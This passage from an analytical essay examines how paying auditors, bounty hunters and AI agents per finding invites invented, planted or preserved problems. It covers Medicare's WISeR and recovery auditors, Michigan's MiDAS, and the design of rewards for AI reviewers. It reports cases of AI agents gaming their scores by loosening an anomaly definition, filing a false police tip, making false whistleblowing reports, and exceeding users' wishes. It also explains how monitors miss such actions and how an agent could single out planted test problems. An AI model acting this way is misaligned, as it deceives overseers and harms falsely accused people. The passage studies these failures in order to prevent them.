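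Most of these protections work only if the doctor persists. Suppose a company refuses a request it should have approved. If the doctor resubmits and wins, the company loses $30, the cost of a second review. If the doctor gives up, it gains $225. Ignoring audits, wrongful refusals would then be profitable unless doctors persisted at least 88% of the time. An appeal takes even more persistence, because the doctor first has to provide the treatment, bill Medicare and wait for it to deny the claim.

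The quality multiplier adds little deterrence. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, points out that a low score reduces payments by only 5–10%. A company with 1,000 paid refusals could fall from the best score to the worst and make up the lost income with 112 more refusals. Removal from the programme, which runs until the end of 2031, would cost it far more. The threat of removal is therefore probably the stronger deterrent, provided the companies believe CMS would carry it out.

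The rules also leave some room for inflating and preserving problems. A company may refuse a request for technical errors, and can earn the same fee as for a refusal on medical grounds. If the doctor resubmits the request more than 120 days after the first decision, CMS treats it as new for payment purposes. A second refusal could then apparently earn a second fee, although CMS states in its shorter summary that it makes a single payment per patient for each treatment.

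### WISeR's first year

EFF sued for records of the programme and published about 1,000 pages of them in September 2026. According to EFF, two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix Health in Washington state, refused more than it approved. In March CMS had written to Virtix about "denial patterns that raise questions", according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*. CMS later demanded a corrective plan from Virtix, but for missing the 72-hour deadline for decisions, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026).

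A high refusal rate doesn't prove that Virtix invented problems. CMS chose these treatments because it suspected that many were unnecessary, and doctors new to the system may have left out documents. A better measure would be the share of refusals that independent clinicians consider wrong, but neither CMS nor the companies have published that figure.

Doctors' complaints fit inflating more closely. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors described nitpicking and reviewers who asked for scans already on file. A company paid for refusals has a reason to be fussy about paperwork, but a badly connected computer system would produce many of the same requests.

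Other failures clearly had little to do with the payment. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, told CMS that its software wasn't ready and that it would automatically approve every request until it was. Approvals earn nothing, so this plan went against its financial interest. Delays seriously harm patients, but they don't earn the company a fee either. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* traces some delays to Innovaccer's faulty web portal and to a billing mismatch in Arizona. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals that Hanson cites, procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved.

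All six companies work under the same formula, so the formula can't explain why one planned to approve everything while another refused most requests. It could still have raised refusals at all of them. To find out, CMS would have to pay some companies a fixed amount per review and compare their decisions. CMS already pays Medicare's regional contractors, which handle ordinary claims, on that basis by covering the cost of their reviews.

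The programme did reduce treatment. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) summarises a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, who compared medical records from the six pilot states with those from the rest of the country. In the first six months, patients in the pilot states received steroid injections for back pain 15% less often than expected, and the other targeted treatments nearly 20% less often. The gap shrank after the first three months.

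Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, adds that treatments CMS had planned to include but left out showed no significant change, so WISeR probably caused the drop. In the raw figures, the injections fell by 7% in the pilot states and rose by 14% elsewhere, so most of the gap came from the rise elsewhere.

Neprash says the researchers can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The payment formula counts every refusal that stands as money saved in either case.

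### Auditors who have to return their fees

Medicare had already been paying auditors by results for years. Its *recovery auditors* are companies that examine claims after Medicare has paid them and keep a percentage of the value of any errors they correct. In 2016 the basic rates ranged from 10.4% to 14.4% and the fees totaled $39.12 million, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare auditors saved program $214M in FY 2016*.

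Unlike the WISeR companies, recovery auditors also earn a fee for finding that Medicare paid too little, so they have some reason to look for errors in both directions. But in 2013 they collected $3.65 billion in overpayments and found only $102.4 million in underpayments, a ratio of about 36 to 1. Hospitals may rarely undercharge, or auditors may look for overpayments because those are larger and easier to find.

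During the trial phase, hospitals and doctors complained that contingency fees made the auditors aggressive. GAO's *Medicare Recovery Audit Contracting*, from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, recounts the complaint and says auditors kept their fees even when an appeal went against them. AAPC's *RACs Can No Longer Keep Fees After Losing Appeals, CMS Says* is more precise about when this happened. CMS tightened the rule twice:

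| Period | What happened to the fee when an auditor lost an appeal |
|---|---|
| Trial phase | The auditor returned it after losing at the first level, but kept it after losing at a later one |
| National programme | The auditor returned it after losing at any level |
| From 31 October 2016 | As before, but CMS paid no fee until the second level of appeal was over |

An auditor who must return the fee for a wrong finding loses only the cost of the work. If the auditor keeps 12% when right, flagging doubtful cases is still profitable as long as some of them are upheld.

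CMS later began penalizing auditors that were wrong too often. According to Morgan Lewis' *CMS Administrator Touts Changes to RAC Program* (2019), auditors must maintain an accuracy score of 95% and an overturn rate below 10%. An auditor that misses either target gets fewer claims to review, and so fewer chances to earn. AAPC's *Here's How RAC Reimbursement Works and Affects You* also found a small bonus in one auditor's contract, which raises the fee by 0.1 percentage points for each point the overturn rate falls below 10%. An auditor on a 15% fee would earn 16% if it never lost an appeal.

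Providers appealed 30.7% of the auditors' overpayment findings, and 18.1% of appealed claims ended in a reversal, according to Snell in *CMS releases FY2013 RAC report to Congress*. Combined with the numbers of appeals, these figures mean that appeals overturned at most about 9% of all findings. For hospital claims, the Healthcare Financial Management Association (HFMA, 2018) reports that the overturn rate rose from 22% in 2015 to 38% in 2016. Those rates are presumably shares of the decisions that hospitals appealed, and hospitals would have appealed their strongest cases.

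These figures can't separate invented problems from honest disagreements. Many disputes were about whether a patient needed to stay in hospital overnight, and two competent doctors can disagree about that. The figures also miss wrong findings that hospitals didn't think worth contesting.

The best evidence on the programme as a whole is favourable. Shi (2023), in *Monitoring for Waste*, estimated that each dollar spent on the audits saved the government $24–29. Shi found no evidence that the audits harmed the health of the patients most likely to lose care because of them, which suggests most of the lost care had little value. Hospitals' administrative costs rose, mostly at the start. This earlier system of paying auditors per finding seems to have done more good than harm, though Shi's study doesn't compare it with paying the same auditors a flat fee.

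Shi's results also bear on the incentive to preserve problems. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, 90% of the savings came from care that hospitals stopped providing because they expected audits. The auditors earned nothing from those savings. They would have made more money if hospitals had kept making the same billing errors every year, so in theory they had a reason not to explain how to avoid them. Hospitals learned how to avoid them regardless of what the auditors did. The WISeR companies are in the same position, because they can't refuse a treatment that a doctor has stopped requesting.

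### Fraud by default in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency, which had no outside auditor on commission, introduced a computer system called MiDAS in October 2013. For almost two years, MiDAS accused people of fraud without a human decision. It compared what people had reported when claiming benefits with what their employers had reported. If the two didn't match, it sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used, and treated a failure to reply as evidence of fraud.

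Some of the mismatches arose because MiDAS could spread a person's earnings evenly across a quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in five weeks, then lost the job and truthfully claimed benefits for the other eight, would appear to have earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks and concealed the income while on benefits.

The penalty was four times the disputed benefits, on top of repayment. A person who had received $2,000 could therefore owe $10,000 before interest. The agency first reviewed 22,427 of the automatic fraud findings and concluded that 93% were wrong. After reviewing all 40,195, it had reversed 85%. It also reversed 44% of another 22,589 findings in which staff had played some part. Human involvement evidently didn't prevent mass error, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. The clinicians who confirm WISeR refusals are better qualified to judge a case, but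 they too usually start from a file in which software has already picked out the faults.

The penalties went to a fund that the agency controlled. The fund's balance rose from about $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to press reports at the time. Some of that growth predated MiDAS or came from correct findings.

MiDAS made false accusations on a larger scale than any other system described so far, and its design was enough to cause this. It averaged people's earnings and treated those who didn't respond as guilty, which would have led to false accusations no matter who received the fines. The software itself gained nothing from the fines. The money may have mattered later, by giving officials less reason to ask why fraud findings had risen so sharply, but the public record doesn't establish that officials set the rules to raise revenue.

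The agency that did the checking was also the party that gained. When a person failed to respond, no one else was there to catch the mistake, so the false acceptance rate for those cases was close to 100%.

### AI agents that audit other models

AI developers use AI agents to audit models for behaviour such as deception or sabotage. An auditing agent typically starts with written instructions about what to look for. It talks to the model, often inside a simulated workplace that it builds, and adapts to what the model does. A second AI, the judge, then reads and scores the transcripts, and people usually look at the worst ones.

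Developers tend to report how often these agents find a known flaw. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic had an agent investigate a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden flaw. A single investigation identified the flaw 13% of the time, and combining many investigations raised this to 42%. Since the model always had a flaw, the test couldn't measure how often the agent would report a flaw in a model without one.

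Comparing models altered to have a flaw with ordinary ones gives some information about false alarms. Anthropic did this with *Bloom* (2025), a tool that writes and runs tests for one chosen behaviour. Its scores separated the altered model from an ordinary one in nine of ten cases. In the tenth, closer inspection showed that the ordinary model behaved similarly, so the apparent false alarm was at least partly a real finding.

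*Claude Code auto mode* (2026) gives the clearest false-positive rate, for Anthropic's two-stage check of what its coding agent is about to do. The quick first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions. The second stage reconsidered the flagged actions more carefully, which lowered the rate to 0.4%. The full system missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

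If agents take a million actions and 100 of them are harmful, a system with these error rates would catch 83 and wrongly flag about 4,000. Only about one flag in fifty would be right, even if the system earned nothing for flagging. Paying it for each flag would make this worse.

Anthropic doesn't describe rewarding these systems for each flag. They run on already trained models and follow written instructions, but two weaker pressures to flag too much remain. A developer who repeatedly adjusts an agent's instructions to raise its detection score may end up with instructions that make it accuse more readily, unless the test also includes models without problems. Instructions to find misconduct also imply that there is some, and that was enough to make models invent a rule violation in the board-game experiment by Wang, Chen and colleagues. An outside auditor whom the developer picks and pays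 is instead tempted to flag too little, which is one argument for assigning auditors at random.

### Changing what counts as an anomaly

An agent that defines what it is looking for can raise its score without making false statements. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, described such a case in *Misalignment Bounty* (2025), a report on a contest for reproducible examples of AI agents misbehaving. An auditing agent loosened the definition of an anomaly, which raised its score.

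Suppose an agent has to find unusual payments among 10,000 whose amounts follow a bell curve. If "unusual" means more than three standard deviations from the average, it will find about 27. If the agent lowers the threshold to two, it will find about 455. A checker who tests each payment against the agent's definition will accept all of them. The agent has labeled ordinary variation as anomalous, and only the change in the definition reveals it.

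The agent really did behave this way in a test, and the case is more relevant than most because the agent's job was to find problems. It is little evidence of how often agents do this. The contest accepted nine of 295 entries, and people entered it by looking for misbehaviour, so its examples are unusual by design. The contest also rewarded people for finding problems, and its list of misbehaving agents would have been far less reliable if all 295 entrants had received a prize.

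### False reports without a payment

Models sometimes report wrongdoing that isn't there, even when nobody gains from the report. When Anthropic released its auditing tool Petri in October 2025, it described tests in which models took on jobs in fictional organisations and came across apparent misconduct. Some tried to report the organisation even when the supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. The settings were artificial, built by an auditing agent to see what the models would do.

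In a later case, in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic disclosed this in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other actions its models had taken on real websites. The tip ended up in the spam folder, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

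Blocking the model's access to live websites would have stopped the tip. Better payment rules would not have, because no known payment or reward depended on it.

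## Which payment rules make honest searching the best choice?

When a reward makes it worthwhile to invent or plant problems, a better payment rule may remove the incentive. We can compare rules using the code-review agent from the payoff model, which earns 1,000 points for each accepted report. One program in ten has a problem, and a search costs 20 points and finds an existing problem half the time. The checker accepts 5% of invented reports. On average, an honest search earns 30 points, an invented report 49 and a planted problem 90.

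### Charging for rejected reports

The simplest change is to pay only for confirmed findings and charge for rejected ones. In training, the charge is a negative reward. In a bug bounty, it can be a deposit that the researcher forfeits if the programme rejects the report. Guessing then loses money if

deposit > bounty × q ÷ (1 − q)

where q is the report's chance of acceptance. Curl paid roughly $1,150 per vulnerability, so a $12 deposit would have made a report with a one in a hundred chance unprofitable. With a $100 deposit, a report would need a chance of at least 8%.

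In *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, the programmer Bram Cohen suggests a deposit of about $100, refunded for earnest mistakes. He admits that people may argue about what counts as earnest, and that swindlers could set up sham bounties to pocket the deposits. A reader of his post proposed giving forfeited deposits to charity, which would also remove the motive to reject valid reports.

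Some programmes on the bounty platform Cantina already require deposits, partly to discourage exaggerated severity, according to Cantina's *Deposits for Bounty Submissions*. Cantina keeps the deposit only in specific cases such as spam, not for an ordinary rejected finding. This protects honest researchers, but also anyone whose invented report looks careful. With a $100 deposit, the one-in-a-hundred guess would remain profitable unless Cantina treated at least 12% of such rejected reports as spam.

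Keeping every deposit would be hard on newcomers. Someone who is right 15% of the time would gain about $87 per report on average, before counting the time spent. But there is a 44% chance that the programme would reject all of their first five reports, which would cost them $500. Someone who is right 5% of the time would lose about $37 per report on average, even if every mistake was honest.

Other programmes slow newcomers down or require more work from them. Immunefi limits them to one report a day until they earn their first payment, and GitHub, in *Raising the bar*, asks them for a working demonstration of the flaw. These requirements can exclude real findings. The security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys but got no bounty, because the reviewers wanted proof that would have required an actual attack.

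Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, modelled what happens when such rules drive researchers away. In their model, researchers and attackers race to find the same serious bugs, but only researchers pay the cost of taking part. Raising that cost by about a third cut the number of expert researchers from 25.8 to 8.8. Attackers then won more races, while the company had fewer reports to check. The company benefited overall only if checking was expensive enough, and that threshold rose with the cost of a breach. The platform might not notice any harm, because each remaining researcher succeeded more often.

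The numbers in this model are illustrative, and the rules look better under more realistic assumptions about attackers. The model also leaves out worthless reports, which the rules are meant to stop. It gives a good reason to count the loss of honest researchers as a drawback, but it doesn't show that deposits do more harm than good.

A charge for rejected reports also does nothing about planted problems, or about a finder that says "nothing found" without looking.

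### Paying for a correct "nothing found"

Suppose the company allows one report per program, deducts no points for rejected reports and awards 50 points for "nothing found". An honest search now earns 77.5 points on average (30 + 0.95 × 50), slightly more than the 76.6 from searching and then inventing a problem whenever the search finds nothing. Saying "nothing found" without looking earns 50, but planting a problem still earns 90.

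The rule fails when problems are rarer. If one program in fifty has a problem, an honest search earns 39.5 points, but the agent can still get 50 without looking. Raising the payment doesn't help, because the agent gets it either way. The company could instead fine the agent for any missed problem that someone later finds. The fine would have to exceed 1,050 points to make searching worthwhile if every missed problem is found, and 2,100 if half are.

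Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied a similar payment in training. They had small models judge short Python functions, half of which contained a bug made by a single change. A model earned b points for answering "correct", which nobody checked. It earned r points for answering "buggy" and supplying an input on which the function really failed. If a share p of its inputs work, reporting a bug pays better than bluffing when

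p × r ÷ b > 1

For one model, p was 73.5%, so the reward for a confirmed bug had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for answering "correct". The rule predicted the results fairly well in tests on code, logic puzzles and school mathematics. No run with a ratio above 1 ended with the model almost always giving the unchecked answer. In some runs with a ratio slightly below 1, the models also stayed honest because they got better at finding proof during training.

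Raising the reward for bugs further led to false reports. With a ratio of 2, two code models recognised about as many correct programs after training as before, but with a ratio of 3, they called about half of the correct programs buggy. These false reports never earned a reward, because no input could make a correct function fail. Training had strengthened the answer "buggy" on faulty programs so much that the models also gave it for correct ones. The payoff model would not predict this, because it assumes that the agent picks the best answer for each program separately. Each code model had only one run at each ratio, but the effect was large in both models.

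Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, reward a model for leaving correct work alone. The model answers a science question, receives a comment that may challenge or support its answer, and then answers again. Its reward depends on both answers:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1.0 |
| Right | Right | 0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |

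These rewards favour caution about changing an answer. Even if a model knows that either its first answer or one particular alternative is right, it should switch only if it is at least 59% sure that the first is wrong. If only the second attempt counted, 50% would be enough.

Training raised the average accuracy of the second answers from 38.2% to 51.5% in a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 45.4% to 55.6% in one with 9 billion. The larger model reached only 53.0% without a separate module that settled the final answer. Rewarding only the correctness of the final answer brought no improvement.

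The rewards in the table also give a model a reason to plant mistakes, because it earns 0.4 more for correcting a wrong first answer than for being right both times. Xu, Zhou and colleagues limit this incentive by applying the reward mainly to the second answer. After training, the smaller model's first answers were slightly less accurate on all three benchmarks, while the larger model's were as accurate as before or more so. These results give little sign of deliberate mistakes, though the researchers didn't test for them. A company that used these rewards for an agent that both writes and reviews code should reward code that was right from the start at least as much as code that was corrected.

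### Letting a test or a correction decide

DARPA's contest made teams prove each flaw with an input that triggered it. *RLAC* (Wu et al., 2025) builds the same idea into training. One model writes a short biography, and a critic names one claim in it that is probably wrong. An outside tool checks that the claim appears in the biography and compares it with Wikipedia. If the claim is wrong, the critic earns 1 and the writer 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed. The critic can't earn the reward by making up a quotation, as critics did in the debate experiment with a weak judge, because the tool looks for the quotation in the text.

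For an 8-billion-parameter model writing eight sentences, training raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9% with 77,000 checks. Checking every fact during training took 439,000 checks and reached 86.7%. The improvement depended on real check results, since a smaller model trained with random results fell from 61.9% to 60.7%.

The critic has to name a suspicious fact every time, even when the biography is accurate. By the sixteenth round, about 60% of the facts it flagged were true. It earned nothing for those false alarms or for approving an accurate biography. A company using this critic as a reviewer would also have to reward correct approval. The tool doesn't assess importance, so a trivial error earns as much as a serious one.

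Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments show that a real check does more than set the right average reward. They compared it with a lottery that rewarded reported problems at random, as often as the untrained model's reports were valid. Both gave the same average reward at the start, but only the check rewarded improvement. In nine pairs of runs with a ratio below 1, all nine lottery runs collapsed into bluffing, while five of the checked runs stayed honest. The researchers also had some success with starting with a large reward for confirmed findings and cutting it once the model had become better at proving them.

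A designer can also reward a critic for the effect of its criticism. In *ProCrit* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), one model decides whether a picture and its caption are sarcastic, a critic comments, and the first model answers again. The critic earns 1 if the answer changes from wrong to right, −1 if it changes from right to wrong, and 0 otherwise, so inventing a flaw in a correct answer earns at most 0. A separate part of the reward encourages the critic to give high marks to correct answers and low marks to wrong ones.

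Rewarding a critic for corrections doesn't guarantee that it gives true reasons. When a question has only two possible answers, any comment that persuades the model to abandon the wrong one earns the full reward. The rule also requires someone to know the right answer, and a company looking for unknown bugs doesn't know it. And if a critic could make the model's first answer worse, it could earn more by correcting that answer. *ProCrit* prevents this by keeping the answering model unchanged while the critic learns.

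### Charging for problems that appear

A company can discourage an AI agent from planting problems by deducting as many points for each problem that appears as it awards for each one that disappears. If that number is 1,000, an agent that creates a problem and then fixes it gains nothing overall.

This idea comes from work on a similar weakness in reinforcement learning. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles around the starting point, collecting the reward for each stretch that led towards the goal.

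Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, solved the problem with *potential-based reward shaping*. The designer assigns each state of the world a number, its potential Φ. For moving from state s to state s′, the agent receives

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. For the code-review agent, the potential could be −1,000 times the number of problems in the program. If γ is 1, creating a problem in a clean program and then fixing it earns

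(−1,000 − 0) + (0 − (−1,000)) = 0

Any sequence of changes that ends where it started also earns zero, because every potential along the way is added once and subtracted once.

The discount factor in the formula matters when later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the company just awards 1,000 points for a repair and deducts 1,000 for a new problem. An agent that repairs an existing problem and recreates it a round later gains 1,000 − 900 = 100 points. Under the formula, the agent earns 190 points for this loop, but the loop has no advantage because leaving the problem alone for two rounds also earns 190.

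Ng and colleagues wanted to give agents hints without changing which behaviour is best. Over a complete run, their payments add the same total to every strategy, so on their own they give an agent no reason to repair anything. A company that does want repairs can pay for the net change over a job:

1,000 × (problems at the start − problems at the end)

A lasting repair then earns 1,000 points, and creating a problem and fixing it earns nothing.

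This also removes the gain from preserving a problem, which came to 10,000 points in the earlier example. If the company deducts points from the agent for each new symptom when it appears, the deductions cancel every later reward. The agent keeps only the first 1,000 points, the same as it would earn by fixing the root cause at once.

The company has to count problems it doesn't know about, which is difficult. If it counts only known problems, the agent loses 1,000 points by reporting one and gets them back by fixing it, so honest searching earns nothing. If the company notices only 90% of planted problems when they appear, planting still earns an average of 90 points (1,000 − 900 − 10), as it did before.

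The agent may also lose points for other people's mistakes. If engineers add five bugs in a week and the agent removes four, it loses 1,000 points despite doing useful work. The company could add a fixed number of points to cover the expected number of new bugs. The rule works best where the company can measure the number of problems fairly well, as in a program with thorough tests that the agent can't change.

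### Scoring forecasts

Instead of paying for reports, the company could ask the agent how likely it is that a program has a problem, and score the answer once the truth is known. A *proper scoring rule* is one that gives a forecaster the highest average score for stating its real belief. The quadratic score is an example:

score = 1 − (outcome − forecast)²

An agent's score is 1 minus the squared difference between the probability it reports and the outcome, which is 1 if there is a problem and 0 if there isn't. An agent that thinks a problem is 50% likely and says so will score 0.75. If it says 90% instead, it will score 0.99 if there is a problem and 0.19 if there isn't, which averages 0.59. Exaggerating therefore lowers its expected score even when nobody can prove that it exaggerated.

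The rule also rewards searching, because a better-informed forecast scores higher. Suppose the company multiplies the scores by 1,000. When one program in ten has a problem, the agent averages 910 points without searching and about 953 after searching, a gain of 43 points that exceeds the search's cost of 20. When only one program in fifty has a problem, a search gains about 10 points, which is less than its cost.

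An agent that can plant a problem can raise its expected score by planting one and forecasting it with certainty. The score rises from 0.75 to 1 if the original chance of a problem was 50%, and from 0.91 to 1 if it was 10%. This works because the score rewards certainty, and planting a problem produces certainty with less effort than searching does.

Prediction markets can also reward people for causing what they predict, such as a terrorist attack. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) addresses this problem by identifying all the proper scoring rules that never reward a forecaster for making the outcome worse for whoever is paying.

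One such rule uses the quadratic score but deducts 1 whenever there is a problem. The deduction doesn't depend on the forecast, so honesty is still the best choice, and a search still gains as much as before. What changes is the value of causing a problem:

| Situation | Quadratic score | With 1 deducted for a problem |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of a problem, honest forecast | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Certain problem, forecast with certainty | 1 | 0 |
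| Certainly no problem, forecast with certainty | 1 | 1 |

The agent now loses by planting a problem and gains by preventing one.

The solution becomes expensive with many forecasters. Shi, Conitzer and Guo prove that, in the worst case, the cost of such a rule relative to one without this protection grows in proportion to the number of forecasters. This is because the company has to pay every forecaster a full score to keep the deduction for a problem. A prediction market can save money by paying each forecaster only for improving on the previous forecast, so the total never exceeds one full score, but subtracting the previous forecaster's score also cancels the deduction.

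A forecast can also affect the outcome. If the agent announces a 90% chance of a bug, engineers may look for it and fix it, which makes the forecast wrong. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* studies this problem, and a coauthor says in a comment that no payment can make honest reports the best choice in that setting. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* offers a remedy for a related case, in which forecasters advise someone who is choosing what to do. Making the forecasters compete in a zero-sum game removes their incentive to steer the choice. This probably wouldn't prevent secret planting, because an agent that planted a bug would know about it and its rival wouldn't.

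### Planting test problems

Searching stops paying when real problems become rare enough. Suppose a search costs only 5 points, but just one program in 1,000 has a problem. Honest searching then loses 4.5 points on average:

0.001 × 0.5 × 1,000 − 5 = −4.5

The company can change this by planting test problems in another 2% of the programs and paying for those too:

0.021 × 0.5 × 1,000 − 5 = 5.5

TrueBit, a system that Jason Teutsch and Christian Reitwiessner described in 2017, relies on the same idea. It pays people to check computations done for a blockchain. If the computations are nearly always right, checkers earn almost nothing, and once they stop checking, cheating becomes safe. TrueBit therefore occasionally forces whoever does the computation to submit a wrong answer, and offers a jackpot for catching it. If k people catch the error, each gets the jackpot divided by 2^(k−1). A lone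 checker who poses as three people would collect only three quarters of the jackpot, so the rule also discourages a form of inflating.

Test problems increase the reward for searching without increasing the reward for any single report. The company could make searching equally attractive without them by raising the reward to 21,000 points, and would give out the same number of points on average. But an invented report that the checker accepts 5% of the time would then earn an average of 1,049 points instead of 49, and the reward for planting problems would rise too.

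The test problems also show how well the agent searches. If it finds half of them, the company can estimate that it finds about half of the real problems, provided both kinds are equally hard to find. Because the company knows where the test problems are, it can partly check a report of "nothing found" and fine the agent for any test problems it missed.

All of this depends on the agent being unable to tell which problems are tests. An agent that could, perhaps from the edit history, would earn about 20 points per program by reporting only those problems, nearly four times what an honest search earns, and the company would see a perfect detection rate. To prevent this, the company would have to hide the edit history, vary how it makes the test problems and keep the list of them where the agent can't read it. It would also have to work on a copy of the code, so that no test problem reaches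 customers.

Planted problems that differ from real ones cause a less obvious failure. Suppose the agent finds 80% of the planted problems but only 10% of the real ones. It earns 16 points per program from planted problems and 0.1 from real ones, so training gives it almost no reason to get better at finding real ones. This risk is serious because the bug-planting models described earlier often produced bugs unlike the ones people make. A company could reduce it by putting back old bugs that people made by accident, as long as the agent can't look up the fixes.

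The agent also needs plenty of correct programs. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained a code model only on buggy programs, within 30 steps it went from recognising 80% of correct programs to recognising none. This was a single run, but the result makes sense because "buggy" was always the right answer in training.

### Combining the rules

The company could combine the 2% of test problems with a charge of 52 points for each rejected report and each planted problem that it traces to the agent. If it traces 90% of them and pays nothing for those, the agent's choices look like this:

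| What the agent does | Average points per program |
|---|---|
| Searches honestly | 5.5 |
| Searches, and invents a problem if it finds nothing | 5.1 |
| Says "nothing found" without looking | 0 |
| Invents a problem without searching | −0.4 |
| Plants a problem | 43.2 |

Honest searching now narrowly beats every strategy except planting. If the checker accepted 6% of invented reports instead of 5%, inventing a problem would earn about 10 points. The company should therefore set the charge well above the minimum, especially in training, where the model may discover reports that the checker wrongly accepts more often.

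To make planting problems less attractive than searching for them, the company would have to deduct at least 94 points for each planted problem it traces. If it could trace only half of them, it would have to deduct at least 969 points for each one it traced.

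## How can a finder be kept from profiting by problems it caused?

In the code-review example, payment rules alone did not remove the agent's incentive to plant problems. The company also had to trace most of the planted problems to the agent and penalize it heavily for them. It can instead keep the payments the same and change what the agent can access, who checks its reports, or which of its actions training rewards. Some of these safeguards have worked against similar behaviour, but no published experiment seems to have tested one on an AI that plants problems in order to report them.

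### Paying only for problems that came first

The simplest safeguard is to keep the finder away from the real program and let it run the tests it needs on a disposable copy. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), each AI reviewer worked in a sealed container with its own copy of the code and no internet connection except to the model itself. It could write files and run any tests without affecting anyone else's software.

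Many companies want the same agent to repair code, which rules this out. They can still save a version from before the agent's first access and try each reported crash on it. Suppose the company saves version 100, and the agent later reports four crashes in version 132:

| Crash | Does the same input crash version 100? | Where the fault came from | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | A change made before version 100 | 1,000 points |
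| B | No | Version 109, by the agent | None |
| C | No | Version 117, by an engineer | None |
| D | No | Version 125, by another AI agent | None |

If the crash is new, the company can find the change that caused it by testing version 116, then the middle of whichever half remains, and so on. Searching 32 versions this way takes five tests.

The company can refuse to pay for crash B without proving that the agent caused it on purpose. But it also refuses to pay for crash C, an honest discovery, so the agent has no reason to look for recent mistakes. Paying for every fault that the agent's own account didn't introduce would solve this, but the company would then pay for crash D too, which makes planting faults profitable again if the other agent is an accomplice.

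The saved version has to predate any earlier job the agent did on the program, or it may already contain the agent's bugs. The test can also reject honest reports, for instance if a file format has changed and the old version can't open the input. The test doesn't stop the agent from preserving existing bugs, either. If the agent leaves an old faulty routine alone, each new symptom will probably crash version 100 too and pass the test, so the company also has to limit payment to once per cause.

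Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, pays people who report security bugs, but its *Security Bug Bounty Program* excludes anyone who wrote the buggy code or helped contribute it. Its *Bug Bounty Program FAQ* also excludes the code's reviewers, which covers an accomplice who approves a bad change. These rules don't cover a friend of the programmer who had no visible part in the change and claims the bounty afterwards.

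Mozilla also gives its own automated tools time to find a bug before it owes an outsider a bounty. *Bug Bounty Program Updates* (2020) set this period at four days from the change that exposed the bug. *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) extended it to seven, because duplicate reports had increased and some researchers were racing Mozilla's tools. The delay is meant to avoid paying for bugs that Mozilla would have found anyway, but it also makes planting easily found bugs less profitable. A planted bug would have to escape the tools for a week, and another researcher might report it first.

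Mozilla's rules show that a large project can run such checks. They don't show how many people the checks have caught or deterred.

### When the author is another copy of the finder

A rule about authorship is harder to apply to AI, because one model can work under many accounts. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, searched public records and found 248,641 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) that AI agents had both written and reviewed. The same product was both author and reviewer in 208,145 of them. Of GitHub Copilot's pull requests with an AI review, Copilot itself reviewed 95.7%.

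If Mozilla's rule applied to products instead of accounts, the reviewing product would earn nothing for finding bugs in any of those 208,145 changes. Even that might not be strict enough, since two products can run the same model. The records are also incomplete. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb set aside 38% of the pull requests that looked like an agent's work, nearly all because the only evidence was the branch name, which users can choose. A company that wants to enforce such a rule should record which model wrote each change when it accepts the change.

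It can also try to stop planted flaws at that point by having someone review every change. To test how well AI does this, Shen and colleagues gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 changes that AI agents had written for Django, a tool for building websites. All 90 passed the original tests, but 55 were wrong according to stronger tests and a later check of the labels. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 45% of the wrong changes at the highest effort setting tested and 67% at low effort. The smaller models accepted at least 49%.

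These mistakes are a useful comparison because a planted bug would also have to pass the existing tests. But they were accidental, and an agent that wanted to hide a flaw might hide it better. On the other hand, the real miss rate may be lower than 45%, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes the task may not have required what the failing test checked. An Opus review cost about 9 cents on average, so it is probably worth running even if it misses many flaws.

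### Auditors who don't choose their clients

The best evidence on independent assignment and re-checking comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had hired and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that this arrangement produced very unreliable reports. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for fine particles, an air pollutant, while independent measurements put 59% of plants above it. Audits often cost less than taking pollution measurements would have, so some auditors presumably didn't take them.

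The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. For about half of them, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
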